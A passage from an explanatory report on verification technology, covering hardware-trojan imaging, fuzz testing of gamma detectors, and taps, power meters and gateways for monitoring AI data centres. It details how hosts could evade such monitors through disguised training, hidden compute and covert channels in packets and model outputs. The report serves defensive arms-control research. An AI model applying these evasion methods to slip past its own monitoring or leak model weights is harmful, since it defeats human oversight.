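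They reduced each cell to the positions of its vias, the small vertical connections that appear as bright dots, and averaged up to 50 copies of each type of cell to remove noise. The software then found all 40 planted changes. It raised fewer false alarms on three of the chips but more on the 65 nm chip, where bright spots in the pictures looked like vias. Even after averaging, cells with different functions looked more alike on the 28 nm chip. On a scale from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical), the average similarity between pairs of these cells was 0.5 on that chip and 0.35 to 0.37 on the others.

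Machine learning may reduce the manual work. *Potentials and Pitfalls of Applying Federated Learning in Hardware Assurance* (2026) describes SEM2GDS, a system that turns microscope pictures back into a layout file. But according to *Overcoming Data Scarcity and Confidentiality in Hardware Assurance via Synthetic Generation* (2026), noise and uneven image quality still make it hard to separate wires, contacts and transistors accurately. Karadağ and colleagues add that software trained on one chip often works poorly on another, and expect people to keep correcting its output by hand. They could reproduce the main results of only seven of the 30 papers that came with published tools or data. Before relying on a laboratory, the parties should therefore test it with planted changes, as the 2023 team did.

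Most published work also deals with older chips. Of the papers that give a feature size, most cover 180 to 28 nanometres. Only four cover 22 nanometres or below, and none covers the newest type of transistor, which reached production around 2022. According to Baker and colleagues, checking a scanned layout against the code that describes the circuit is an open research problem. Such checks are still needed even if designers try to leave no room for a trojan. In *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* (2025), 23 designers in four teams tried to secure 7-nanometre layouts in this way, but three attackers found weaknesses in even the best ones.

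Some alterations to a chip add no visible circuitry, so pictures that show no changes do not prove that the chip is unaltered. Dorschel and colleagues advise designers of high-security chips to use only cells that are easy to tell apart. The parties could follow this advice for a custom chip, but not for a microcontroller bought from a shop.

Using fewer parts shortens the search, but even a complete check can miss an alteration that the pictures do not show. A person who spent ten seconds on each transistor could compare a whole 6502 with the published map in about 12 hours. At the same rate, checking the cells of the 28 nm chip would take nearly six months, working day and night.

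### Testing the whole detector with random settings

Pictures of a chip do not show what software the machine is running. Vavrek and colleagues proposed testing the detector, electronics and software together with *differential fuzz testing*. Fuzz testing gives a program random inputs to see whether it misbehaves, and the differential version compares two sets of outputs from the same inputs.

The inspector places a radioactive source in front of the detector, measures it at a series of random settings and keeps the series secret. The host then takes the equipment away for certification. When the inspector gets it back, the inspector repeats the series and compares each new spectrum with the original:

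χ²/ν = (1/*J*) Σ (*pⱼ* − *p′ⱼ*)² / (*pⱼ* + *p′ⱼ*), for *j* = 1 to *J*

Here *pⱼ* and *p′ⱼ* are the counts in channel *j* before and after, and *J* is the number of channels (1,024 in the demonstration). As in IBX II, the division accounts for the randomness of radioactive decay, and the result should be close to 1 if nothing has changed.

The demonstration used a four-inch cube of sodium iodide, a small Linux PC and a weak caesium-137 source. Each series had 100 measurements of 30 seconds, or 50 minutes in total, with random values for the amplification and the pulse width. Vavrek and colleagues then hid two alterations in a software library, where a check of the main program's source code would not find them.

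One alteration was active only between 2 and 3 p.m., when the parties were due to measure a warhead. It duplicated 10% of the gamma rays to conceal that the host had removed 10% of the nuclear material. In the inspector's series, the computer's clock was also set to random times between 1 and 4 p.m., so about a third of the measurements fell in the active hour. Of the 100 comparisons, 38 exceeded the alarm threshold of 2, whereas none did on the unaltered system.

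The other alteration added or dropped counts to bring the total close to an expected value. The random settings changed the total, which triggered the alteration, and 70 of the 100 comparisons raised an alarm. The researchers had to use a threshold of 4 for this test, probably because the detector drifted more between the two series. The unaltered system still gave one very high reading, possibly because the detector had just started up.

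Both tests succeeded because the random settings included the triggers. If an alteration were active for only one minute a day, and the inspector set the clock to random times over 24 hours, 100 measurements would have a 7% chance of hitting that minute. A 95% chance would require about 4,300 measurements, or 36 hours. Vavrek and colleagues also describe an alteration that activates only when the detector detects uranium or plutonium. A caesium source would never reveal it, so the inspector might have to bring uranium and plutonium sources, which would be harder to arrange.

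The photomultiplier's drift with temperature is another difficulty. The researchers ran both series in the same place within a few hours, but an inspector might have to repeat the series weeks later in another country. Extra equipment to correct the drift would give the inspector more to check.

A follow-up compares the suspect detector with one that the inspector has kept safe. In *Inter-detector differential fuzz testing for tamper detection in gamma spectrometers* (2026), Li, Vavrek and Peisert used three sodium-iodide detectors and caught a representative alteration, even when the two detectors compared came from different manufacturers and had different resolutions. The inspector can keep the reference detector at home, as long as the comparison allows for normal differences between detectors.

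Simple inspection devices are harder to test this way. TRIS, for example, gives users little or nothing to adjust, and Vavrek and colleagues note that an information barrier typically shows only one to six bits. A green or red lamp reveals a changed spectrum only if the change moves the result across the threshold. The inspector could partly compensate with test sources close enough to the threshold to pass about half the time, since a small alteration would then change how often they pass.

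### How little inspectors could check under New START

The original method assumes that the inspector gets the equipment back. But Glaser, Philippe and colleagues (2016) write in *The Application of Virtual Proofs of Reality to Nuclear Safeguards* that inspectors have traditionally handed over their sensors permanently before an inspection. In that case, the inspector would have to repeat the series at the site, just before the secret measurement.

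Under New START, inspectors could check little at that point. The host had eight hours to examine the equipment, but the inspectors, according to Vavrek and colleagues, mainly confirmed that the neutron detectors counted faster near a radioactive source. They did little or nothing to find out whether someone had altered the counter's software. They also had little time, because the *Annex on Inspection Activities* required them to name the site they wanted to visit within four hours of arriving in the country.

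A 50-minute fuzz test might fit into such a visit, but taking a chip apart would not, so the laboratory has to do that work on copies between inspections. New START allowed 18 inspections a year, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. If the parties bought a new batch for each inspection and destroyed five chips from it, the laboratory would have to photograph 90 chips a year. At 36 hours per chip, the time needed for the 28 nm chip, one microscope would have to run for 135 days. Those 36 hours covered only about one square millimetre, and many commercial chips are larger. The features of a 6502 are large enough to see with an optical microscope, so the laboratory could examine a new sample for every inspection much more easily.

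## Work out which monitoring devices in an AI data centre can stay simple

States might agree to limit the most powerful AI systems if they saw them as a shared danger, for example because such systems could help terrorists obtain weapons of mass destruction or could escape human control. Baker and colleagues argue that governments may refuse to hold back unless they can check that their rivals are too. Large-scale AI work takes thousands of specialised chips for months, so inspectors could monitor the data centres that house them. The host would declare what its chips were doing, and the inspector would look for undeclared work. Both would need to trust that the monitoring devices could not steal the host's AI models, sabotage its computers or miss a forbidden training run.

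### One design for everyone

Baker and colleagues recommend that all parties use the same device design, which should be as simple as possible, open-source, mutually vetted and perhaps jointly developed. The host would scan the devices to confirm that they contain nothing extra, take a random sample apart, and oversee manufacture and assembly. It would also limit what the devices can transmit, for example by keeping them off the internet. The inspector would buy from suppliers it trusts, vet the design for itself, use tamper-evident cases and regularly check a random sample of them.

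PNNL's engineers wanted much the same at Mayak, but a data centre would need far more devices. Narrow error margins might require a sensor or tap for every AI chip, which would mean making and installing millions of them. Random inspection is more effective with so many devices. To hide a training run on a tenth of the chips in a data centre, a host would have to alter about a tenth of the sensors. An inspector who took apart 30 randomly chosen sensors and could recognise the alteration would have a 96% chance of finding at least one altered sensor (1 − 0.9³⁰). A single device on the building's main network connection lacks this protection, because altering it alone might be enough to hide the run.

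### Four types of device

These are the main devices, from the simplest to the most complex:

| Device | What it reveals | How precisely | What an inspector has to examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optical splitter or isolator | Nothing alone; it only controls where light goes | The copied signal is exact but dimmer | Glass parts, connections and case |
| Power or temperature sensor | How hard the chips are working, and sometimes the type of work | Hidden work worth 6% to 116% of a chip's capacity could escape a power meter | Probe, amplifier, converter, clock and memory; every power cable to the chips |
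| Network tap | The data in one cable, or fingerprints of the data | Exact for what it records, but blind to other cables | Optical receiver and its signal processor; FPGA or network card; configuration and keys |
| Analysis computer | Whether the records match the declaration | Depends on the software and on how exactly it can repeat a calculation | Processors, memory, operating system, analysis programs and often AI chips |

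A splitter sends part of the light in a glass fibre down a second fibre. An isolator lets light through in only one direction. Neither contains any logic, so an inspector can check them by measuring the light at each end and cutting a few samples open. But splitting weakens the signal, and according to Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, updated in April 2026, it is unresolved whether the links between AI chips have enough light to spare. Some short links use a wide type of fibre for which no suitable amplifier exists, so the host would probably have to replace their transmitters and receivers before adding a splitter.

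### The gap in data rates

IBX II, the warhead checker built on a 1970s processor, stores about 2,000 one-byte events a second. A 100-gigabit-per-second network link, typical at the edge of a data centre, carries 12.5 billion bytes a second, about six million times as much. A 1 MHz processor would receive 12,500 bytes per clock cycle, and it needs several cycles to handle a single byte.

Links inside the building are faster. Cisco (2026) shows port speeds for the networks between AI servers rising from 100 to 3,200 gigabits per second on a chart covering 2020 to 2030. The paper also puts the traffic of one AI rack at well over 100 terabits per second. Between chips in the same rack, a single electrical lane can carry 224 gigabits per second, and each chip uses many lanes.

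| Source of data | Bits per second | Bytes per second | Compared with IBX II | Bytes per tick at 1 MHz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBX II at a typical inspection | 16,000 | 2,000 | 1 | 0.002 |
| User traffic of 256 AI chips (estimate) | 0.77 billion | 96 million | 48,000 times | 96 |
| Link at the edge of a data centre | 100 billion | 12.5 billion | 6 million times | 12,500 |
| One copper lane between chips | 224 billion | 28 billion | 14 million times | 28,000 |
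| One fast port between servers | 800 billion | 100 billion | 50 million times | 100,000 |
| One rack of AI servers | 100 trillion | 12.5 trillion | 6 billion times | 12.5 million |

A somewhat newer processor, such as the 16 MHz microcontroller in the UK-Norway device, would still be too slow, because the 100-gigabit link would deliver about 780 bytes per clock tick.

An analogue circuit gives IBX II one number per pulse, but a network tap can't simplify its data this way because any byte could matter. Random sampling reduces how much the tap has to store, though the receiver must still keep up with the link's full speed to pick out even one message. An optical switch could connect one receiver to many fibres in turn, so the inspector would need fewer receivers.

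### Turning light into bits

Even a tap that only copies data needs a complicated chip in its receiver, which makes it harder to authenticate. Fast links commonly use PAM4, a scheme in which each symbol is one of four brightness levels and represents two bits. At 100 gigabits per second on one beam, the receiver has to identify 50 billion symbols a second. The fibre and the electronics blur each symbol into the next, so a digital signal processor measures the incoming signal, removes the distortion, works out where each symbol begins and corrects errors.

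Like the converter chip in IBX II, this processor supplies all the data that the rest of the device uses. If someone altered it to pass on harmless data in place of the real data, even an open, minimal and perfectly built tap would record the false data.

Copper cables are even harder to tap because no passive splitter works on them at these speeds. According to Cankaya, a 224-gigabit signal can lose up to 45 decibels, which leaves about one thirty-thousandth of its power, so the tap has to digitise and rebuild it. One option is to insert a *retimer*, a chip that cleans up a signal and sends it on, but current models each add about 60 nanoseconds of delay and give outsiders no access to the data. Another is to ask network switch makers to add a monitoring output. Either option would need a manufacturer's cooperation and at least a year before production could start.

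The parties could avoid much of this complexity by slowing the link to the outside world. Cankaya estimates that 256 AI chips answering users' questions send out only 0.77 gigabits a second. A 10-gigabit link would be ample, and such links normally use two levels of brightness, which much simpler circuits can tell apart. Loading a one-terabyte AI model over it would take about 13 minutes. The slower link would be better suited to a data centre that only serves users than to one that constantly brings in new training data.

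### Network cards or FPGAs

After the receiver, a minimal tap has to find where each message begins and ends, separate the address information from the content, record the time, and calculate a hash of the content. It signs the hash and sends it to the inspector, while the host keeps the original data in case the inspector asks about it later. Cankaya calculates that doing this at 400 gigabits per second would use less than a quarter of a mid-range FPGA that costs about $4,000.

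A quarter of that FPGA is about 130,000 programmable cells, roughly 30 times the number of transistors in a 6502. The tap is simple for network equipment, but nobody could check its circuit by eye.

A designer could instead use a programmable network card, often called a smartNIC, which combines network ports with processors that run ordinary software. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* reports on a workshop in Berkeley where about 40 people discussed such equipment. Network cards were easier to use in experiments, but FPGAs had better security properties. A researcher can change the software on a card quickly, but an inspector would have to authenticate that software as well as the processors and the card's firmware. An FPGA tap can work without any software, so an attacker has no program to take over.

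The German company Infodas sells an FPGA-based network card for classified networks. It configures the chip in a secure facility after manufacture, so the factory does not know the final circuit. The Deutsche Börse stock exchange uses dozens of FPGA devices to record trading data with precise timestamps. These products show that FPGAs are fast and reliable enough for a tap. They are weaker evidence that two rival states could trust an FPGA-based tap, because the exchange chooses its own recorders and the traders it monitors do not get to build or store them.

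It therefore makes sense to build early experiments with network cards and move to FPGAs for anything inspectors will rely on. Inspectors would still need to establish whether they can trust the FPGA's configuration file and the software that produced it.

### Where to put the taps

Taps cost least at the edge of the data centre, where a few fibres carry all the traffic to and from the outside. For a site with 200,000 AI chips, Cankaya allowed for 100 times the expected user traffic and still needed only about 150 FPGAs and 300 optical transceivers, totalling $885,000. xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, built from the type of equipment he used in his calculation, cost about $9.3 billion, so the taps would add roughly 0.01%. The $885,000 covers the parts but not the cost of authenticating them.

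Taps at the edge can record users' requests and the answers, but not the numbers that chips exchange during training. Taps on the network that connects the chips to storage could show when the host loads a model or a set of training data, for an estimated 0.3% to 0.5% of the cost of the data centre. Taps on the optical links between AI chips would add 0.2% to 1.5%, depending on how close they are to the chips. Even taps on these links could miss an entire training run if they are placed only between groups of chips, because more than 9,000 of Google's AI chips can work as one group and the run could finish without sending data outside it.

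Encryption limits what an inspector can learn from a tap, wherever it is placed. Baker and colleagues point out that a tap is of little use unless the data are unencrypted or the host shares the key. Hosts are likely to resist sharing keys that are still in use, but they could give them later to a secured computer that does the checking.

Hidden information can also pass through a tap inside an AI model's ordinary answers. These answers vary slightly because chips round numbers differently, and a host could choose among the possible answers to encode a message. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) estimates that this could carry about 0.1 bits per token, where a token is a word or part of one. If 200,000 chips each produced 2,000 tokens a second, the hidden channel would carry 40 megabits per second, enough to send out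 a one-terabyte model in under three days. This worst case assumes that the host controls every answer. Making the calculations exactly repeatable would largely close the channel.

### How far the tap prototypes have got

Cankaya and colleagues designed a gateway that would hash all traffic at the edge of a data centre, with splitters that let each party watch the other's devices. It would also rewrite unused parts of the address information and send messages on a fixed schedule, so that neither those parts nor the timing could carry a secret code. The version they reported in June 2026 was a simulation written in Python that handled about 39 megabits per second, roughly 2,600 times slower than a 100-gigabit link.

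They expect a small team of engineers to build a hardware demonstration in a few months, with parts costing less than the team's time. Earlier researchers cleaned address information at 100 gigabits per second with a repurposed network switch, so the speed is realistic, but their system assumed that one party owned and trusted the switch. The gateway will face a harder test when independent engineers try to sneak information past it.

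### Computers that analyse the records

A hash shows that certain data passed through a cable, but not whether the rules allowed them. Another computer has to take the original data from the host, confirm that they match the hash, and rerun some of the declared work to see whether it produces the same result. Random checks keep the work manageable. If the host had falsified 0.1% of its records, checking 3,200 records chosen at random would give a 96% chance of finding at least one false record.

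Each check may involve running a large AI model, which in practice requires AI chips that no inspector can examine transistor by transistor. An inspector could in principle imitate such a chip on simpler, trusted hardware. An expert told Baker and colleagues that doing so would multiply the cost by about 10,000, so it would be practical only for very small tests.

### Power sensors on a single chip

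Power sensors don't need to read network data. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a commercial current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200, an AI chip, and recorded the current 10 million times a second with an ordinary laboratory oscilloscope. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 programs unrelated to AI.

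One program distinguished training, *inference* (running a finished model) and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models it had not seen before. Training is recognisable mainly because the chip regularly pauses its calculations to write new values into the model. Memory speed limits this step, so the chip briefly draws less power.

Gargiulo and Kulp then tried four ways of disguising training as inference. The software detected three of them at least 99% of the time, even without examples of that disguise. The fourth scattered small training updates among long stretches of inference, and the software detected it only 48% to 88% of the time. Adding a check for the brief drop in power raised this to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69%, so a host using them would need more chips or more time.

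The oscilloscope is a complex instrument, but the final device might not need one. Reducing the sampling rate 256-fold, to about 39,000 measurements a second, hardly changed the accuracy. A 16 MHz microcontroller would have about 400 clock cycles for each measurement, which should be enough to record it. The inspector could then examine a coil, an amplifier, a converter and a small microcontroller, much as they would when inspecting a warhead device.

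Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a method similar to template matching. The method recorded the supply current of an H200 doing its declared work, then flagged anything that differed from that recording. It caught all 188 episodes in which the chip switched from declared inference to hidden training, usually within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. It needed no examples of training or of attempts to disguise it.

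The recording of declared work has the same weakness as a golden warhead, because the host may falsify it. Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings that set the alarm threshold. The method then missed every part of one well-hidden training run, with no increase in false alarms that might have warned the inspector. To prevent this, the inspector would have to ensure that the host did no training during the recording. A test to expose a falsified recording would have to run training on the chip that resembles the declared work as closely as the host's hidden training might. Undisguised training would not work as a test, because the method still flagged more than 99% of it.

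Both experiments used a single chip. Kimpson's AI model had 168 million adjustable values, far fewer than the most advanced models have. His probe also did not measure the current that the chip draws through its slot in the computer, so an inspector would have to account for every path through which power can reach the chip.

### One meter for a whole building

A meter on the building's main power supply would be much easier to install than thousands of probes. In a large training run, the chips calculate together and then exchange results, so their total power rises and falls about once a second. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated this pattern and tracked it with a sonar method that can follow a rhythm as it slowly speeds up or slows down. In five-minute observations, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with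 false alarms 1% of the time.

The meter only has to take two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. A typical billing meter averages over minutes, so it would miss the pattern. A temperature sensor would probably miss it too, because a chip and its cooling system take time to warm up and cool down. Temperature is more useful for interpreting a power reading, since it affects how efficiently a chip uses energy.

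This analysis is simple enough for a processor like the one in IBX II. It splits the readings into 16-second pieces that start eight seconds apart and measures the strength of 23 frequencies in each. At five readings a second, each piece contains 80 readings, so a straightforward calculation needs 80 × 23 × 2 = 3,680 multiplications every eight seconds. A 1 MHz processor has about 2,000 clock cycles for each multiplication, and a 6502 needs several hundred to multiply two 16-bit numbers.

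Kimpson and colleagues tested eight ways to disguise training, and only one worked well against the method. A host that drastically varied the amount of work in each cycle could hide training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but the method still caught at least 87% of such runs over a day. In small experiments, this disguise also increased the computation needed to reach the same training result by 93% to 267%.

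These results come from simulated power readings, so they are much weaker evidence than measurements from a working data centre. The simulation also left out large batteries, which could smooth the building's power use until no pattern remained. Operators already have a legitimate reason to do this, because swings in power use cause problems for the electricity grid. An inspector would therefore want the meter placed between the batteries and the chips.

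### How much work a power meter can miss

Recognising training is easier than measuring how much computing a chip has done. The energy used per operation depends on the format of the numbers and on their values. Kimpson, Baker and Graham measured this on an Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026). Operations with 16-bit numbers used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), while the hidden operations that needed the least energy, those with 8-bit numbers, used as little as 0.51.

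A host can exploit this range by declaring 16-bit work, running it in the cheapest way, and using the energy it saves for hidden work. If the declared work takes up a share *h* of the chip's capacity, the hidden work cannot exceed the smaller of

*h* × (2.19 − 1.10) / 0.51 + 0.26 and 2 × (1 − *h*)

The first limit comes from energy, and the 0.26 allows for about 41 watts of uncertainty in the power the chip uses when it is not calculating. The second comes from time. The hidden work has to fit into the time that remains, but the chip can do 8-bit operations twice as fast. The two limits meet when *h* is 0.42, where both equal 1.16. A chip that is officially 42% busy could therefore hide more operations than it could do at full speed in the declared format.

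That figure is pessimistic because it assumes that the hidden work multiplies zeros, which takes the least energy and trains nothing. Kimpson and colleagues worked out a schedule that matched the expected energy and hid work equal to at least 41% of capacity. With the tightest restrictions, including rerunning the declared work under known operating conditions, the limit on hidden work fell to 5.9%. But rerunning the work requires the complex analysis computer that using a power meter was supposed to avoid.

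Baker and colleagues describe a cruder approach, which is to count the hours during which chips are active and compare them with the hours that the declared work should have taken:

expected chip-hours = declared operations / (peak operations per hour × efficiency)

Suppose a host declares a training run of 10²⁵ operations on A100 chips, and the meters count 22.3 million chip-hours. The run would need that many if the chips achieved 40% of their peak speed. If the inspector believes 50% was possible, the run should have needed only 17.8 million, which leaves a fifth of the counted hours unexplained. The host may have hidden something or may just have written slow software.

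### Rules that a power meter could check

Whether these errors matter depends on the rule:

| Rule | Would power measurements be enough? |
|---|---|
| The chips must stay switched off | Yes, if the inspector has found every power supply |
| A data centre for inference must not run large, synchronised training | Probably, if tests at real data centres confirm the simulations |
| Nobody may secretly use more than a certain number of operations | Only if the limit is high compared with the capacity of the data centre |
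| A model must pass safety tests before release, or must not learn from certain data | No, because power use does not identify the model or the data |

A rule that chips must be switched off is much easier to check than a rule that they must be idle, because a chip without power can't do any work. An idle A100 drew between 63 and 96 watts in the experiments, and the uncertainty in that figure could by itself hide work worth 26% of the chip's capacity.

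Whether a power meter is accurate enough to check a limit on operations depends on the size of the data centre. Suppose the parties prohibit secret training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations, the level at which a US executive order temporarily required companies to report. At full speed, 10,000 A100s could do 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days. Even if the meter missed 116% of that, or 2.8 × 10²⁵ operations, the hidden work would stay well below the limit. With 100,000 chips, it could miss 2.8 × 10²⁶ operations, nearly three times the limit. The tightest restrictions would reduce this to 1.4 × 10²⁵, safely below the limit. Newer chips are faster, so fewer of them could exceed the limit, and somebody would have to measure their energy use again.

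The margin would also shrink over time. Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations, so an amount of hidden work that is harmless today may become dangerous later. Baker and colleagues therefore expect devices outside the chips to be most useful in the early years of an agreement.

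## Decide what to do when the processor cannot be simple

A microcontroller is enough for a power meter, but a network tap needs a very fast receiver, and rerunning AI work takes AI chips. No inspector can check these receivers and AI chips transistor by transistor. Researchers have proposed two ways to handle this problem. One is to make a single chip that both the host and the inspector trust. The other is to let each side use its own chips, compare the results, and share only parts simple enough for both to inspect.

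### One chip that both sides trust

With a shared chip, the parties would have to do the difficult checking on only one design and could then install the same chip in every data centre. It would fit in places with no room for two rival sets of equipment, such as inside an AI server. A factory would make it in large numbers, so the parties could afford to destroy many copies.

The AI chip itself is a poor candidate for verifying its own work. Baker and colleagues note that when one chip both runs the AI work and verifies it, tighter security may mean delaying or redesigning the whole product, which its maker has commercial reasons to avoid. They expect such verification features to keep flaws that let a host bypass them unless there is a major effort to fix this, perhaps including replacing millions of chips. A separate verification chip avoids this conflict between security and the maker's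 commercial interests. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a three-part report, proposes putting AI chips in a tamper-resistant enclosure with a processor that monitors their use. The design would be open source, which seems necessary if rival states are to accept it inside their most valuable computers.

A factory could still make something different from the open design. Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, examined how an attacker could interfere at each stage from design to manufacture. Cankaya and colleagues single out three attacks from that survey, and each calls for a different check:

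| Attack | How it works | A check that could catch it | How the check could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious ready-made circuit | Designers license blocks such as memory controllers from other companies, and one block contains a trojan | Use only blocks with public source code, and review them | Reviewers overlook a rare trigger |
| Altered doping | The factory changes the impurities that control how a transistor conducts, without changing its shape | Supervise production and test samples electrically | Pictures look normal, and the trojan stays inactive during tests |
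| Swapped silicon | Someone puts a different piece of silicon in the right package | Escort the silicon to the packaging plant and open samples afterwards | The sample happens to contain only genuine chips |

No software update can repair any of these after delivery.

Ilhan and colleagues found that no single technique gives enough protection, so they propose several layers of defence. The layers have to differ in kind, because an attacker would choose an alteration that several of them miss. For example, a source code review, an X-ray and a comparison with the layout files can all miss altered doping.

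Checking every chip this thoroughly would be very expensive, so Ilhan and colleagues would set the level of assurance according to how much damage an altered chip could do. In a network tap, the chip that calculates the hashes would need the most checking. A chip that controls the cooling fan would need much less, as long as it has no connection to the data.

Someone also needs access to the factories that make the chips. Chip manufacturing is secretive, and a few companies dominate it. Ilhan and colleagues suggest neutral authorities that could verify production, and ways to share manufacturing data without exposing trade secrets. With so few companies, there would be fewer factories to supervise. But the authorities' staff would need access to closely guarded processes, and both sides would have to trust them.

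Nuclear states have not managed this kind of cooperation even for much simpler equipment. In *The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament*, Yan and Glaser observed that almost every nuclear-armed state had experience designing information barriers, but that they shared no standard. Yan and Glaser proposed a joint effort to design a barrier that inspectors could authenticate.

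### Separate chips for each side

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) argues for a system that inspectors could add to existing data centres quickly. It recommends giving very low priority to general-purpose processors or AI chips that two rival states could both trust. Instead, the host and the inspector would each supply computers they trust, rerun samples of the declared work and compare the results.

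This approach is attractive because neither side has to convince the other that its chips are clean. Even if a trojan in the inspector's computer copies the host's AI model, it can't get the copy out if the host sees every bit that leaves the computer and can stop anything unexpected. The parties can also buy most of the equipment now, while a new chip would take years to design and produce.

States prefer to trust their own devices. According to *A physical unclonable neutron sensor for nuclear arms control inspections*, they have collected their own data wherever possible, using their own ground stations and satellites. But these detect little of what happens inside a sensitive facility. In a data centre, the inspector's devices have to work inside the host's building, so the host will want to control what leaves them.

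Princeton researchers found a way to inspect nuclear warheads that relies on physical parts instead of a processor. Yan and Glaser describe how the host preloads a set of non-electronic detectors with the negative of the picture that neutrons would make after passing through a genuine warhead. The inspector then exposes the detectors to neutrons that have passed through the inspected item. If the item is genuine, the positive and negative cancel, so the inspector never sees a picture. AI monitoring can't avoid computation, but it can use glass parts to control which computers receive which data.

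### One packet's route through the gateway

Cankaya and colleagues designed a gateway, called the Secure Gateway Device, for the edge of a data centre. Suppose a user asks a chatbot a question. An AI server produces one word of the answer, wraps it in about 200 bytes of standard text and sends it out in a *packet*, a small unit of network data. The gateway can read the packet because it sits just inside the point where the data centre encrypts its outgoing traffic.

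The packet starts with a *header*, which contains addresses and other delivery information. The host can choose some of these values freely and could use them to leak data. For example, a server picks a 32-bit starting number for each new connection, so it could leak four bytes of a secret each time. When the data centre opens a connection itself, it also picks one of about 28,000 port numbers, which could carry almost 15 bits. A component called an *active warden* overwrites such values and sets unused padding to zero. It keeps a table of the original values so that replies still reach the right program.

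The new values must be unpredictable, because an outsider who could guess them might take over the connection. But if one party chose them, it could hide a message in them. The host and the inspector therefore each supply a random number generator, and the gateway combines their numbers, much as the parties would combine numbers from sealed envelopes to pick a chip. In place of an envelope, each generator commits to its number, for example by sending the number's hash, before revealing it. The gateway compares the two numbers bit by bit and writes a 1 wherever they differ and a 0 wherever they match. If the host's number is 1011 and the inspector's is 0110, the result is 1101.

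The generators do this in bulk beforehand so that packets don't have to wait. Optical splitters let both sides watch the warden's output and confirm that it used the agreed numbers. A small gap remains because whoever reveals second knows the result first, and could fake a breakdown to avoid a number it dislikes. To close it, the parties should count a missing number as a fault.

Next, the warden holds the packet briefly and releases it on a fixed schedule, so that the host cannot communicate through timing. In 10 milliseconds, a 100-gigabit link can carry up to 625,000 packets of this size, and the host could convey 19 bits by choosing how many to send. It could convey far more through the order of the packets, because it controls every connection. The warden therefore also fixes the order and the number of packets each connection sends in each period.

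A processor that the inspector trusts then hashes the packet's content. Hashing each packet separately would put the host at risk of revealing short packets to the inspector. An AI model chooses from roughly 200,000 tokens, so the inspector could hash every possible one-token packet and find the match. At the speed of a bitcoin-mining chip, the inspector could make 5.2 × 10²⁰ guesses in a month, enough to identify a plausible sequence of up to about seven tokens. Cankaya and colleagues recommend putting at least ten tokens in each packet or calculating one hash for a larger group, such as 100 packets.

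Hashing packets in larger groups also saves storage. With one hash per packet, a data centre with 100,000 chips would produce about 200 petabytes (200 million gigabytes) of hashes a year. But if one hash covered a whole month's traffic, the inspector would have to rerun a month of work to check it.

Finally, the hash is sent to the inspector on its own fibre. A splitter gives the host a copy, which the host compares with a hash calculated from its own records. The hash then passes through a *re-timer* that the host controls, which turns the light into an electrical signal and back into new light. This removes any message hidden in the timing or colour of the original light. A second splitter sends a copy of the new signal back to the inspector's processor, as a check that the host has not changed the hash.

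| Part of the gateway | How the parties check it |
|---|---|
| Random number generators, one from each side | Neither can control the combined number |
| Active warden | Both sides compare its output with the agreed numbers |
| Inspector's hash processor | The host recalculates every hash |
| Host's re-timer | The inspector's processor compares what went in with what came out |
| Splitters and isolators | Both sides examine them physically |

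The splitters and isolators, which contain no logic, are the only parts that both sides have to trust. Cankaya suggests making them easy to replace, so that either side can remove one without notice and take it to a laboratory.

### Rerunning work on an AI chip that nobody trusts

The inspector still needs AI chips to rerun the calculation behind a hash. Cankaya would split this job between a small *instructor*, which one side trusts, and a powerful *executor*, which that side doesn't have to trust. The instructor gives the executor the inputs of the declared calculation but not the result that the host claimed, so an altered AI chip can't fake a match by copying that result. When the executor returns its own result, the instructor compares it with the host's.

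The host could try to get around this by hiding the claimed result in the inputs and preparing the chip to look for it there. Text prompts have plenty of room to hide it. The inspector would be safer using chips that the host has never held.

The comparison also requires both calculations to give exactly the same result. AI chips round numbers at every step, so the order of the steps matters. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits gets 1,000 if it adds 4 to 1,000 and then adds another 4, but 1,010 if it adds the two 4s first. Two computers that correctly run the same calculation could therefore get different results. Cankaya and colleagues report that many AI systems already give identical results when the hardware, software and group of requests processed together stay the same. In 2026, the Chinese company DeepSeek published software that makes a leading model's results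 independent of how requests are grouped. The host would have to record the conditions of each calculation so that the inspector could reproduce them.

### When the two sides disagree

If the results differ, at least one of them is wrong, but the difference doesn't show which. Suppose the hash on the fibre does not match the one the host calculated. The inspector's processor may have sent stolen data disguised as a hash, or the host may be making a false accusation. Cosmic radiation may also have flipped a bit, or the two sides may have grouped the packets differently.

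The parties could start by recalculating the hash from the host's stored packets, on several computers and with both sides watching. If the result matches the inspector's value, the inspector's processor was right, because the host could not realistically find different data with the same hash. If it matches the host's value, the inspector's processor may be at fault, or the host may have changed the stored packets later. A third recorder on the same fibre, perhaps supplied by a neutral state, could show which happened, but only if neither side could have tampered with it.

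Such disputes could arise even if everyone is honest. With one hash per packet, the gateway for 100,000 chips would calculate about 6.3 × 10¹⁵ hashes a year. One error in every 10¹⁵ hashes would produce about six disputes a year.

Cankaya warns that if the parties dismiss mismatches as malfunctions, a cheat can disguise an attack as a malfunction, but if they treat every bug as a violation, false alarms will soon destroy the agreement. They therefore need to test the system beforehand to learn which faults occur in normal use. They also need to agree on a series of steps, each disclosing more than the last, that ends by establishing whether the mismatch was caused by an error or deliberately.

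### What a deliberate fault could reveal

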